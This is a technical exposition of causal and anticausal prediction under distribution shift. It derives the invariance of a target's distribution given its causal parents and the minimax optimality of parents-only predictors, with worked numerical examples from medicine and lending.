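# Causal and anticausal features under distribution shift: when predicting from causes resists changed or manipulated inputs

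## Background: causes, effects and distribution shift

A predictive model is a rule that uses inputs, such as a patient's age, habits and test results, to guess a target, such as whether the patient has a certain disease. Inputs can have different causal relations to the target. Smoking helps cause lung disease, a cough results from it, and yellowed fingers merely accompany it because smoking produces both. A model can use all of these inputs as long as new patients resemble the old ones. When the population, the measuring equipment or people's behaviour changes, which statisticians call distribution shift, some inputs may still predict the target as before while others no longer do. Researchers who study causal and anticausal features ask how an input's causal relation to the target affects its usefulness after a shift. An anticausal feature, or effect feature, is an input that the target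 causes. A non-causal feature is any input that does not cause the target, including both effects and mere correlates.

### Prediction and risk

Let X stand for the inputs, Y for the target and f for the predictor, so that f(x) is the guess for a case with inputs x. A loss function ℓ puts a price on each mistake. In classification it is often 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; for numerical targets it is often the squared error. The risk of f is its expected loss,

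R(f) = E_P[ℓ(Y, f(X))],

where P is the joint distribution of X and Y, that is, how often each combination of inputs and target turns up. Nobody knows P. What people have is a finite set of examples, and the usual method, empirical risk minimisation, picks from some class of candidate rules the one with the lowest average loss on those examples. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, set out why this works. With high probability the true risk exceeds the average training loss by at most a term that shrinks as examples accumulate and grows with the flexibility of the class. The result needs every example, past and future, to be an independent draw from the same P, an assumption that goes by the abbreviation i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed).

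Testing on held-out data still relies on the assumption that the distribution will not change. Developers usually split their data at random, train on one part and measure the loss on the other, so both parts come from the same distribution. The test score estimates the risk only under that distribution.

In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) took a mammography model trained on images from Duke University and tested it on images from elsewhere. The model first classifies the edge, or margin, of a breast lesion and then estimates whether the lesion is malignant. Its performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. For margins, the model's AUC was 0.95 on the Duke test images, 0.63 on images from Emory University and 0.70 on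 images from the vendor iCAD, whose labels cover only one type of margin. Two other models with the same training data fell about as far, which suggests that the cause was the data rather than one model's design. For malignancy, the three models' AUC fell by 0.12 on average, but this drop is much less certain than the drop for margins because the sites' confidence intervals overlap and the Duke and Emory test sets each held only about a hundred images or fewer.

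### A structural causal model

We need an account of how the data come about to describe what differs between two such hospitals. A structural causal model provides one by assigning each variable a function that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything else that affects the variable. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) explains causal graphs with an example small enough to write out in full, in which we take damage to skin cells as the target.

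| Variable | Mechanism | Relation to the target |
|---|---|---|
| S, exposure to sunlight | S := f_S(N_S) | causal parent |
| G, genetic predisposition | G := f_G(N_G) | causal parent |
| Y, damage to skin cells | Y := f_Y(S, G, N_Y) | the target |
| C, skin cancer | C := f_C(Y, N_C) | effect feature |
| V, vitamin D level | V := f_V(S, N_V) | correlate, through S |

In this model's graph, arrows run from S and G to Y, from Y to C, and from S to V. S and G are the causal parents of Y because their arrows point to it, and C is its child. The sign ":=" marks an assignment, which has a direction, unlike an ordinary equation. Sunlight sets the vitamin D level, and solving the equation for S would not make vitamin D a cause of sunshine.

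If the graph has no loops and the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution splits into one factor for each mechanism:

P(s, g, v, y, c) = P(s) P(g) P(v | s) P(y | s, g) P(c | y).

Probability theory allows many other factorisations of the same distribution, such as one that starts with P(c) and works backwards. These are equally correct mathematically, but their factors do not correspond to separate processes in the world.

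An intervention sets or alters the mechanism of one variable and leaves the other mechanisms alone. Suppose a health service brings everyone's vitamin D up to a high level with supplements. In the model this replaces the assignment for V by the constant "high" and deletes the arrow from S to V. The notation do(V := high) marks the difference between setting a variable and merely observing its value. For skin damage the two give

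P(y | do(V := v)) = Σ_s P(s) P(y | s), but P(y | v) = Σ_s P(s | v) P(y | s).

Suppose half the population gets a lot of sun. Of these people, 80% have high vitamin D and 60% have skin damage. Of the others, 20% have high vitamin D and 10% have skin damage. Among people with high vitamin D, the rate of damage is then 50%, because most of them have spent time in the sun. If supplements then give everyone high vitamin D, the rate in the whole population stays at 35%, but a predictor trained on the old data would assign everyone a 50% risk.

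Interventions in this technical sense need not be deliberate. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) distinguish hard interventions, which fix a variable at a constant, from soft ones, which change its function or its noise. The supplements are a hard intervention on V, while a run of rainy summers is a soft one on S. They argue that every change in a real distribution comes from a change in at least one mechanism, and hypothesize that small changes usually affect only a few mechanisms at a time. This empirical hypothesis can fail. For example, a new hospital may differ from the old one in its patients, scanners and doctors' habits all at once.

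Suppose the data contain V, G, Y and C but no record of sunlight. S is then a hidden confounder, an unobserved common cause of the target and one or more inputs. Vitamin D still predicts skin damage, but we cannot tell from the correlation alone whether vitamin D harms the skin, skin damage raises vitamin D, or something else drives both. Leaving S out also breaks the factorisation, because the unexplained parts of V and Y now share a source and are no longer independent. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give a toy example of two genes that correlate equally strongly with a trait, and so predict it equally well in an undisturbed population. Disabling the gene that causes the trait weakens it, but disabling the other, which only shares a cause with the trait, has no effect on it.

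### Environments and kinds of shift

An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, a state or a time period, with its own joint distribution P_e(X, Y). Two environments can have the same causal graph but differ in one or more mechanisms. Researchers classify these differences by which parts of the joint distribution change.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. A clinic that moves to a district with older patients may meet this kind of shift if age is among the inputs and people of a given age and condition fall ill as often as before. An existing model can still predict badly even though P(Y|X) is stable. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) warn that learning from finite data may favour a simple function that fits well where training inputs were common and badly where the new inputs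 lie. The problem is worse outside the range of the training inputs, where the training data do not determine P(Y|X) at all, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows formally. Any prediction there rests on assumptions about the shape of the function.

Label shift, also called prior probability shift or target shift, is the reverse case: P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose a test flags 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. If half the population is ill, a person who tests positive has a 90% chance of having the disease. If one person in ten is ill, the chance is 50%. P(Y|X) has changed, although the test works as before. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) gives a more extreme example, in which a system trained on the digits 0 to 9 is used on binary numbers, so a scrawl that might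 have been a 1 or a 7 can now only be a 1.

P(Y|X) can also change because the link between inputs and target has itself changed, which many authors call concept shift. Castro and colleagues describe health centres that grade the same image on different scales, or whose annotators differ in experience. Without further assumptions about the change, there is no reason to expect a rule learned at one centre to work at another.

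Which category a shift falls into depends on the predictor's inputs as well as on what changes in the world. Suppose the skin example moves to a sunnier region, so that only P(s) changes. This is covariate shift for a predictor that uses sunlight and genetic predisposition, and label shift for one that uses only skin cancer, because damage becomes more common but leads to cancer at the same rate as before. It is neither for a predictor that uses only vitamin D. If the share of people with a lot of sun rises from 50% to 80% in the invented figures, the rate of damage among people with high vitamin D rises from 50% to about 57%, and the distribution of vitamin D among people with damage also changes. The same pattern appears across hospitals. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* argues that what people describe as variation in a disease's prevalence between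 sites is really variation in the prevalence of its causes.

### Causal and anticausal tasks

The kind of shift to expect depends partly on whether a model predicts from causes or from effects. In their 2012 paper, Schölkopf and colleagues call prediction causal when the inputs cause the target and anticausal when the target causes the inputs.

Predicting splicing from a genome sequence is a causal task. When a cell uses a gene, it copies the gene into RNA, cuts some stretches out of the copy and joins the rest, and the sequence helps determine where the cuts fall. Genome statistics differ between species, but the basic splicing machinery may have changed little in evolution, so a model of that machinery might carry over from one species to another.

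Reading a handwritten digit is an anticausal task. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention guides the hand that produces the image. The label therefore causes the pixels, but the predictor infers the label from the pixels.

The two directions suggest different factorisations. In a causal task, P(X) P(Y|X) follows the order of events, and P(Y|X) is the mechanism. In an anticausal task, P(Y) P(X|Y) follows that order, and the P(Y|X) needed for prediction depends on both factors through Bayes' rule. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism and the distribution of the cause are independent, in the sense that neither carries information about the other and a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. If so, it is natural to expect covariate shift in a causal task and label shift in an anticausal one, where a predictor can be corrected if the change in P(Y)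 is known. Covariate shift can still occur in an anticausal task. González and colleagues point out that if two classes never overlap in their inputs, a change in class frequencies leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, and so meets the definitions of both shifts. This is a counterexample to the claim, which *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) attributes to Moreno-Torres and colleagues, that covariate shift occurs only when the inputs cause the target.

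To tell whether a real task is causal or anticausal, we need to know how its labels were produced. For images, Castro and colleagues propose asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of the skin would not change a biopsy result, so predicting the result from the photograph is anticausal. The edit could change a dermatologist's verdict of "benign" or "suspicious" on the same photograph, so predicting that verdict is causal. Digit recognition is anticausal if the label records what the writer intended, but causal if it records what a later annotator saw. Some tasks are harder to classify. A radiologist's report may draw on blood tests as well as the scan, so the image is only one of the label's causes. Tabular data are often even more mixed, with causes, effects and correlates of the target in the same table.

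### The choice of inputs

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, illustrate the choice of features with a bank that wants to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. Income may affect repayment directly. Education may predict it only because both depend on social background, which the bank does not observe. An all-features predictor, the best predictor on the training data that uses every available input, would use both income and education. A parents-only predictor would use only income, and so lose some accuracy on the bank's existing customers. Next year's applicants may differ from this year's, and applicants who know the rule may change their inputs to get a better score.

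When inputs may later change, or people may change them deliberately, much of the literature recommends predicting only from the causes of the target, because the way those causes produce the target can stay fixed while everything around it changes. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, accept this reasoning when the data contain every cause, but note that in practice predictors that use only causes frequently fail to beat predictors that use all the inputs, even when the test environments differ substantially from the training ones. They argue that one reason is that real data often omit some of the causes, and a non-causal feature can then stand in for an unrecorded cause.

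## Why prediction from causes survives changes to the inputs

A parents-only predictor estimates P(Y | parents), the distribution of the target given its direct causes. In a structural causal model, no intervention on variables other than Y changes this distribution. The proof is short, and Bühlmann (2018) calls it trivial in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, but it uses assumptions that real data may violate.

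### The derivation

Take a target Y and other variables X₁, …, X_p whose causal graph has no loops. Write pa_Y for the values of Y's parents and pa_j for those of X_j's parents. As in the skin example, the joint distribution has one factor for each mechanism:

P(x₁, …, x_p, y) = P(y | pa_Y) ∏_j P(x_j | pa_j).

An intervention on variables other than Y replaces some of the factors in the product and may also change which variables those factors depend on. Y's factor stays as it was, so the new distribution is

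P′(x₁, …, x_p, y) = P(y | pa_Y) ∏_j P′(x_j | pa′_j).

We still have to show that P(y | pa_Y) is the conditional distribution of Y given its parents under P′. This needs an argument because Y also appears in the factors of its children.

First, sum over the descendants of Y, meaning every variable that Y affects directly or through others. Begin with descendants that have no children. Each of them appears only in its own factor, which sums to 1 and drops out. Working backwards removes the rest in the same way. The variables that remain, apart from Y, are its non-descendants nd, which include its parents:

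P′(y, nd) = P(y | pa_Y) P′(nd).

Dividing by P′(nd) gives P′(y | nd) = P(y | pa_Y). The right-hand side depends only on the parents, so once we know them, the other non-descendants tell us nothing more about Y. This is the local Markov property. Averaging over those other variables changes nothing, and therefore

P′(y | pa_Y) = P(y | pa_Y)

for all parent values that occur both before and after the intervention.

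In the skin example, a supplement programme replaces P(v | s), and a treatment that stops damaged cells from turning cancerous replaces P(c | y). Both factors sum to 1 and drop out, so the rate of skin damage at a given level of sunlight and genetic predisposition, P(y | s, g), stays the same.

Bühlmann reaches the same result from the structural equation Y := f(parents, ε), where the noise ε affects only Y and its descendants and is therefore independent of the parents. Given the parents, the distribution of Y then depends only on f and the distribution of ε, and the intervention changes neither. Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, turn this into a definition with three conditions: the function is the same in every environment, the noise has the same distribution, and the noise is independent of the parents. It follows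 that P(y | do(parents := x)) = P(y | parents = x), so our prediction is the same whether we set all the parents or only observe them, which the supplements showed is not true for vitamin D.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, prove the result in linear models for both hard and soft interventions, and note that it extends to changes in the graph among the other variables. They warn that it may fail for indirect causes. For example, latitude affects skin damage through exposure to the sun. If people at every latitude spend more time indoors, the relation between latitude and damage changes even though the relation between exposure and damage stays the same.

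### Autonomy and independent mechanisms

Economists worked on this idea long before machine learning researchers did. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo with first stating formally that interventions on other variables leave the relation between a target and its direct causes unchanged. In 1944 Haavelmo discussed the idea as "autonomy", a term he took from his colleague Ragnar Frisch, and illustrated it with a car. Tests on a flat, dry road may give a very accurate relation between throttle pressure and top speed, which is all a driver needs. But that relation can break down as soon as any part of the car changes, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics that govern the parts continue to hold.

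Haavelmo treated autonomy as a matter of degree, relative to a class of possible changes. A relation that combines several others is usually less autonomous than the ones it combines, because a change in any of them can disrupt it. A predictor that uses effects of the target is such a relation, since it depends on the mechanisms that produce those effects as well as the one that produces the target. Haavelmo also distinguished autonomy from constancy in past data, because a fragile relation can look constant as long as nothing disturbs it.

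Peters and colleagues compare the activity of pairs of yeast genes in undisturbed cells and in cells with a gene outside the pair knocked out. The activity of YMR321C varied clearly more in the knockout cells. Given the activity of YPL273W, however, the distribution of YMR321C activity did not differ significantly between the two groups. For other pairs, the conditional distribution did change. The result for the first pair is compatible with an invariant mechanism but does not establish one, because a test can fail to detect a real difference.

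Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, treats autonomy as part of a broader principle of independent causal mechanisms, in which a system consists of modules that "do not inform or influence each other". The paper's example uses the altitudes and average temperatures of weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but the temperature at a given altitude may be similar in both because the same physics produces it. The distribution of altitude at a given temperature also depends on how many stations each country has at each height, so it may differ between the two countries.

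The derivation above needs only the principle's claim about influence, that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. The claim about information is the basis for the earlier expectation that causal tasks undergo covariate shift. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) offer the intuition that a mechanism is a property of the physical world and does not depend on what we feed into it. This is more convincing for air temperature than for loan repayment, where a new bankruptcy law could change how likely people with the same income are to repay.

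Observational data alone cannot establish whether a regression equation with Y on the left describes how Y comes about. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, points out that different causal models can produce the same observed distribution but imply different effects of an intervention. Reading the equation causally therefore requires an assumption from outside the data.

### A running example

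The following model is small enough to work out by hand:

Y = X₁ + e₁, X₂ = Y + e₂,

where X₁, e₁ and e₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. X₁ is the only parent of Y, and X₂ is an effect feature.

The parents-only predictor is X₁. Its error is e₁, so its mean squared error is 1. The all-features predictor is (X₁ + X₂)/2. It gives both inputs equal weight because each differs from Y by noise of variance 1. Its error is

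Y − (X₁ + X₂)/2 = (e₁ − e₂)/2,

which has a mean square of 0.5. A predictor that uses only the effect would be 2X₂/3, with an error of about 0.67. On the training distribution, then, the effect alone is a better guide to Y than the cause alone, and using both is best.

The table gives the mean squared error of all three predictors after an intervention, without any retraining.

| Change | All-features, (X₁ + X₂)/2 | Parents-only, X₁ | Effect only, 2X₂/3 |
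|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Shifting the mean of X₁ to m | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 + m²/9 |
| Setting X₂ to a constant c | 1.25 + c²/4 | 1 | 2 + 4c²/9 |
| Both | 1.25 + (m − c)²/4 | 1 | 2 + (m − 2c/3)² |

**Interventions on the parents.** Shifting X₁ harms neither the parents-only nor the all-features predictor. Bayes' rule explains why the second one is safe:

P(y | x₁, x₂) ∝ P(y | x₁) P(x₂ | y).

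The distribution of X₁ does not appear in this expression. However, a shift in X₁ changes the distribution of Y, as under label shift, which changes P(y | x₂) and makes the effect-only predictor worse.

The same holds in larger graphs for the Markov blanket of Y, which consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) proves that if the data contain the whole blanket, the distribution of Y given the blanket is stable under interventions on any causes of Y. So if only the causes of Y change, a model that uses the whole blanket doesn't need to drop Y's effects to keep this relationship stable.

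When a target has several parents, its relation to all of them together survives. In one of Jakobsen's examples, X₁ has variance 1 and causes X₂ with coefficient α, and both cause the target X₃, with coefficients γ and β respectively. Randomising X₂ lowers the covariance of X₁ and X₃ from γ + αβ to γ, because X₁ no longer acts through X₂. The equation X₃ = γX₁ + βX₂ + noise holds both before and after the randomisation.

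**Interventions on the children.** Setting X₂ to c replaces P(x₂ | y), so both P(y | x₂) and P(y | x₁, x₂) change, while P(y | x₁) does not. X₂ no longer carries any information about Y, but the all-features predictor still gives it half the weight. Its error is now

Y − (X₁ + c)/2 = X₁/2 + e₁ − c/2,

and the three terms contribute 0.25, 1 and c²/4 to the mean square. Even if c = 0, the average value of X₂ in training, the error is 1.25 instead of 1, because the predictor gives X₁ only half the weight it now deserves. If c = 4, the error is 5.25. It has no upper limit as c grows, which is the starting point for proofs that the parents-only predictor is minimax optimal.

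Tople, Sharma and Nori (2020), in *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning*, make the same point about Markov blankets in general. They accept that predicting a disease may require using its symptoms, but a model that does so depends on the implicit assumption that nobody will intervene on the symptoms. A drug that lowers fever without curing the infection would violate that assumption.

**Interventions on all inputs.** If both X₁ and X₂ change, P(y | x₁) is the only one of the three conditional distributions of Y that stays the same. The damage to the all-features predictor depends on the difference between m and c, so changes to the two inputs can partly cancel out. In *Causal Transfer Learning*, Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues describe a case with the same causal chain, where A causes Y and Y causes Z. The three variables might be blood-cell measurements in mice, and knocking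 out a gene affects both A and Z. If A is a noisier predictor of Y than Z is, a method that selects features by their accuracy on normal mice will choose Z, or A and Z together, and its predictions for the altered mice may be extremely biased. Predictions from A alone stay as accurate as before.

The derivation does not depend on who changes the input. An applicant who alters an input to get a loan intervenes on it just as an experimenter would. Góis and colleagues credit Horowitz and Rosenfeld with showing that when applicants do this, predictors that use only causes face covariate shift.

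The error rate can change even when P(Y | parents) stays the same. In the running example, the error of predicting from X₁ stays at 1 because the noise has the same variance at every value of X₁. In the earlier skin figures, leaving genes aside, 60% of people who get a lot of sun have damage, compared with 10% of the others. The best yes-or-no guess from sunlight is therefore wrong for 40% of the first group and 10% of the second. If the share of people who get a lot of sun rises from 50% to 80%, the overall error rate rises from 25% to 34%, although both risk estimates are still correct. The error rises because more people are in the group that is harder to predict, and no other rule based on sunlight would do better.

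### The conditions

The guarantee for a parents-only predictor rests on four conditions:

- The change leaves Y's mechanism alone, including the distribution of its noise.
- The inputs include every direct cause of Y.
- No hidden confounder affects both Y and its observed causes.
- The new values of the causes lie within the range where the predictor learned the function.

A treatment that repairs damaged skin cells would violate the first condition, as would a switch to doctors who grade damage more strictly. Peters and colleagues think it is often possible to verify that nobody has intervened on the target, which is plausible in a laboratory where the experimenters know which gene they disabled. The condition is harder to check for future environments. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that training data can show whether a relation was the same across past environments but not whether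 it will hold in the next one, and they believe that no useful guarantee is possible without some assumption that it will.

The second and third conditions ensure that the noise in Y's equation is independent of the observed parents and has the same distribution in every environment. A hidden confounder makes the noise depend on the parents. Borriero and colleagues show that the function and the noise distribution can then still be the same in every environment, a property they call weak invariance. P(Y | parents) can change anyway, because it also depends on how the confounder affects the parents.

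The derivation also assumes that the graph has no loops. Peters and colleagues allow some feedback among the inputs, but none that passes through the target. If people who notice skin damage start to avoid the sun, damage affects exposure, so the noise in Y reaches exposure, which is one of Y's parents.

Environments can also differ in which cases enter the data, which is not an intervention. Schölkopf and colleagues cite work by Amos Storkey on data sets in which a case's inclusion depends on an effect of the target. Suppose a clinic in the running example records only patients with a high X₂. A patient with a low X₁ gets in only if e₁ or e₂ is large, so Y tends to exceed X₁ among the recorded patients. P(y | x₁) therefore differs between the clinic and the population, although every mechanism is the same.

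### Why a fitted model can still fail

The proof is about the true P(Y | parents), but a real predictor only estimates this distribution, and covariate shift can magnify the estimation errors.

A model that predicts from causes can still fail when the inputs change, for example because it cannot represent the true relationship. Suppose Y = X², X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in training, and the model can only fit straight lines. The best line is x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of about 0.006. If X later lies between 1 and 2, the error of this line is about 1.34, roughly 240 times as large. The best line for the new range is 3x − 13/6, which would again have an error of about 0.006. X causes Y and the mechanism is constant, but the best straight-line approximation depends on where the inputs lie, so more training data from the old range would not help.

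Where the old and new input ranges overlap, a standard remedy is to weight each training example by P′(x)/P(x), so that the training set resembles the new population. Weighting cannot make up for inputs that never occur in training. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note that such methods therefore need assumptions about the ranges of the training and test data. They assume a linear relation instead, which avoids the overlap problem but requires the same relation to hold outside the range of the training data.

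Small samples cause trouble even if the model has the right shape. In the running example, suppose we know that Y is proportional to X₁ and estimate the slope from n cases. The estimate b differs from the true value of 1 by chance, and the mean squared error in a new environment is

1 + (b − 1)² E′[X₁²],

where E′ is the average in the new environment. The squared error of the slope averages about 1/n. With 100 cases and no shift, the expected error is therefore about 1.01. If the mean of X₁ moves to 10, E′[X₁²] is 101 and the expected error is about 2. A slight error in the slope, almost invisible near zero, has become as costly as the noise itself.

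Tople and colleagues include this problem in their theorem on predictors that use only causes. They assume that every new input could have occurred in training and that the class of models contains the best function of the causes. Even so, their bound on the difference between the new loss and the training loss includes a term for how much the disagreement between two candidate models can change from the old distribution to the new one. For example, two lines with the same intercept and slopes of 1 and 1.1 are 0.1 apart at X₁ = 1 but 1 apart at X₁ = 10, so training data near zero give little help in choosing between them for the new environment.

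## Bounds on the worst-case risk

The worst-case risk of a predictor is its largest expected loss over a stated set 𝒫 of possible test distributions. A predictor is minimax optimal if no alternative has a smaller worst-case risk. For squared error, this means that it minimises

sup_{P ∈ 𝒫} E_P[(Y − f(X))²]

over all predictors f, where sup is the largest value, or the limit that the values approach if there is no largest one.

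Which predictor is optimal depends on 𝒫. If 𝒫 contains only the training distribution, the all-features predictor is optimal. If 𝒫 lets the target's own mechanism change arbitrarily, no predictor has a useful guarantee. Bühlmann describes a case between these extremes, where we have data from a few environments, such as ten countries, and want predictions that hold up in a much larger set, such as all countries. The parents-only predictor is minimax optimal if the inputs may change arbitrarily between environments while the target's mechanism stays the same.

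### The minimax proof

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove this by pairing every possible test distribution with another one in which only the parents are of any use.

Write x_S for the values of the parents, x_N for the values of all other inputs, and m(x_S) = E[Y | x_S] for the parents-only predictor. The set 𝒫 contains the distributions in which Y has the same distribution given its parents as in training. Take any Q in 𝒫 and build from it the decoupled distribution

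p(x_S, x_N, y) = q(x_S, y) q(x_N).

Under P, the parents and the target have the same joint distribution as under Q. The other inputs also keep their joint distribution, but they are now independent of the parents and the target. Since the distribution of Y given its parents has not changed, P also belongs to 𝒫.

Now consider any predictor f. Once we fix x_N, f is just a function of the parents, and no function of the parents has a lower expected squared error than m. Therefore

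E_P[(Y − f(X_S, X_N))²] = ∫ q(x_N) E_Q[(Y − f(X_S, x_N))²] dx_N ≥ E_Q[(Y − m(X_S))²].

So for every Q, the worst-case risk of f is at least the risk of m under Q. This holds for the distributions that are worst for m, so f cannot have a lower worst-case risk than m. The argument also works for other losses if m(x_S) is the prediction with the lowest expected loss at each value of the parents.

An intervention could produce the decoupled distribution. In the skin example, it could shuffle the vitamin D levels and the cancer diagnoses among the patients. If some of the other inputs cause the parents, as latitude affects sun exposure, the intervention also has to set the parents, because otherwise they would still depend on the shuffled values.

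In the running example, where Y = X₁ + e₁ and X₂ = Y + e₂, the effect X₂ has variance 3. Suppose an independent draw from the same distribution replaces it. The error of the all-features predictor becomes

Y − (X₁ + X₂)/2 = X₁/2 + e₁ − X₂/2,

with a mean square of 0.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 2, compared with 0.5 in training. The parents-only error stays at 1. Each input still has exactly the distribution it had before, so a check that looked at the inputs one at a time would find nothing wrong.

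### Conditions of the theorem

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues state a linear and a nonlinear version. In the linear version, Y is a linear function of the inputs in the invariant set plus noise that is independent of those inputs and has the same distribution in every environment. The nonlinear version drops these requirements and compares m with all continuous functions of the inputs. Both versions assume that the distribution of Y given the invariant set is the same in the test environment as in training.

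The proof also requires all the distributions in 𝒫 to have densities with respect to one common product measure, which ensures that the decoupled distribution belongs to 𝒫. The condition would fail if two inputs were tied together in every possible environment. For example, if all the data come from one year, a patient's age nearly determines the year of birth. No intervention could make the two independent, so the proof would not rule out a predictor that used the year of birth in place of age.

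The theorem holds for any invariant set, and the parents are one such set when nobody intervenes on the target. If only X₁ can change in the running example, X₁ and X₂ together are also an invariant set. The all-features predictor is then minimax optimal, with a risk of 0.5 instead of 1. The parents-only predictor is optimal only if the possible changes include changes to the effects.

Bühlmann's version is for linear models and squared error. The set 𝒫 contains every environment, however extreme its inputs, in which Y's structural equation and noise distribution stay the same and the noise is independent of Y's parents. The causal coefficients, those in Y's structural equation, minimise the worst-case risk over 𝒫.

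The running example shows what extreme inputs add. Consider the predictor aX₁ + bX₂ after an intervention that sets the inputs to x₁ and x₂. Its mean squared error is

1 + ((1 − a)x₁ − bx₂)².

Unless a = 1 and b = 0, some choice of x₁ and x₂ makes this as large as we like. The parents-only predictor is therefore the only linear predictor with a finite worst-case risk. The decoupling argument gives a smaller penalty for using X₂ but needs no extreme values. *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View* (Meinshausen, 2018) also connects causality with robustness to changes in distribution. A different predictor can be minimax optimal if there is a hidden confounder or the changes are limited in size.

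A worst-case guarantee may seem too pessimistic when nobody is choosing the environment to do harm. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore also compare average performance, in a linear model where the effect is X₂ = γY + e₂ and the coefficient γ varies at random between environments. If γ has mean zero, a predictor fitted to pooled data from all the training environments does no better on average than the parents-only predictor. If γ has a nonzero mean, the parents-only predictor does better on average once γ varies enough. In the running example, the all-features predictor learned its weights where γ = 1. If γ has mean 1 and variance v in later environments, that predictor's average error is 0.5 + v/2, which is lower than the parents-only predictor's only when v is below 1.

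### A stable predictor with an unstable error

The parents-only predictor can remain correct while its error rises, as in the skin example. Its risk under squared error is the average variance of Y given the parents, and this average depends on how common each value of the parents is.

Suppose that a person's type of work is the only cause of next year's income, with these invented figures in thousands:

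| Type of work | Possible incomes, equally likely | Best guess | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 38 or 42 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-employed | 40 or 60 | 50 | 100 |

If 10% of people are self-employed, the mean squared error is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 100 = 13.6. If the share rises to 60%, the error rises to 61.6. The best guesses are still 40 and 50, so retraining on new data would not change them. A rise in the overall error therefore doesn't show that the target's mechanism has changed. We would have to check whether the error has changed within each group.

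The linear version of the theorem excludes this case, because its noise has the same distribution at every value of the parents. The parents-only risk then equals the variance of the noise in every environment. In the nonlinear version, the worst-case risk is the largest variance of Y at any value of the parents, which is 100 here. If that variance has no upper limit, every predictor has an infinite worst-case risk and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over another.

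Predictors with the same finite worst-case risk can still differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose a rule guesses 45 for salaried people and 50 for the self-employed. Its error for salaried people is 29, compared with 4 for a guess of 40, but its worst-case risk is still 100, so it is also minimax optimal. The better reason to choose 40 is that the parents-only predictor has the lowest risk of any predictor based on type of work, for every mix of the two groups.

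### A bound for fitted models

Tople and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much a fitted model h's loss can increase from its training data to a new environment. They needed the bound for research on privacy, because attackers can exploit overfitting to infer whose records a model was trained on.

Let L_P(h, Y) be the risk of h under P, and let L_P(h, h′) be the average loss when we treat the predictions of another model h′ as the right answers. The discrepancy distance, which Tople and colleagues take from Mansour and colleagues, is

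disc(P, P*) = max |L_P(h, h′) − L_{P*}(h, h′)|,

where the maximum is over all pairs of models in the class under consideration. This is the disagreement term described earlier, and the target does not appear in it.

For example, take models of the form bX₁, with slopes b between 0 and 2, and measure loss by absolute error. The predictions of two models at x₁ differ by the difference in their slopes times |x₁|. Slopes differ by at most 2, so the discrepancy is twice the change in the average of |X₁|. If that average rises from 1 to 3, the discrepancy is 4. If the slopes have no limit, the discrepancy is infinite.

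To derive the bound, let g be the model in the class with the lowest risk under the training distribution P. The loss must be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, which means that going from one value to another directly never costs more than going through a third. Absolute error and the 0-or-1 loss both qualify. Applying the inequality once in each environment gives

L_{P*}(h, Y) ≤ L_{P*}(h, g) + L_{P*}(g, Y),

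L_P(h, Y) ≥ L_P(h, g) − L_P(g, Y).

We subtract the second line from the first. The difference between L_{P*}(h, g) and L_P(h, g) is at most the discrepancy, so

L_{P*}(h, Y) − L_P(h, Y) ≤ disc(P, P*) + L_{P*}(g, Y) + L_P(g, Y).

Adding the ordinary generalisation error, L_P(h, Y) − L_train(h, Y), to both sides gives the full bound:

L_{P*}(h, Y) − L_train(h, Y) ≤ disc(P, P*) + [L_P(h, Y) − L_train(h, Y)] + L_{P*}(g, Y) + L_P(g, Y).

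The standard result for i.i.d. data described earlier bounds the term in brackets, which reflects overfitting. The last two terms are the losses of the best training model in the new and old environments.

For models that use only the parents, g is m, because P(Y | parents) stays the same and the class contains m. If the parents determine Y exactly, m is never wrong, so the last two terms vanish and only the discrepancy and the overfitting remain. A class that may use every input is at least as large, so its discrepancy and its limit on overfitting are at least as large. Its best training model may also rely on inputs that no longer predict Y after the shift, which would make L_{P*}(g, Y) positive. The bound for parents-only models is therefore never larger than the bound for models that may use every input.

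Tople and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of digits, where the label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the others. In training, every picture with label 1 is red, and colour alone is enough to predict the label without error. A model that uses colour fails if the colours change, while one that uses shape does not.

This example violates the theorem's assumption that every new input was possible in training, since a red 3 was not. If the assumption holds and Y has no noise, a model that is right on every possible training input is also right on every new one, because the new inputs are among the old ones and have the same answers. L_{P*}(g, Y) is then zero for the all-features class too, so the only remaining advantage of parents-only models in the bound is their smaller class.

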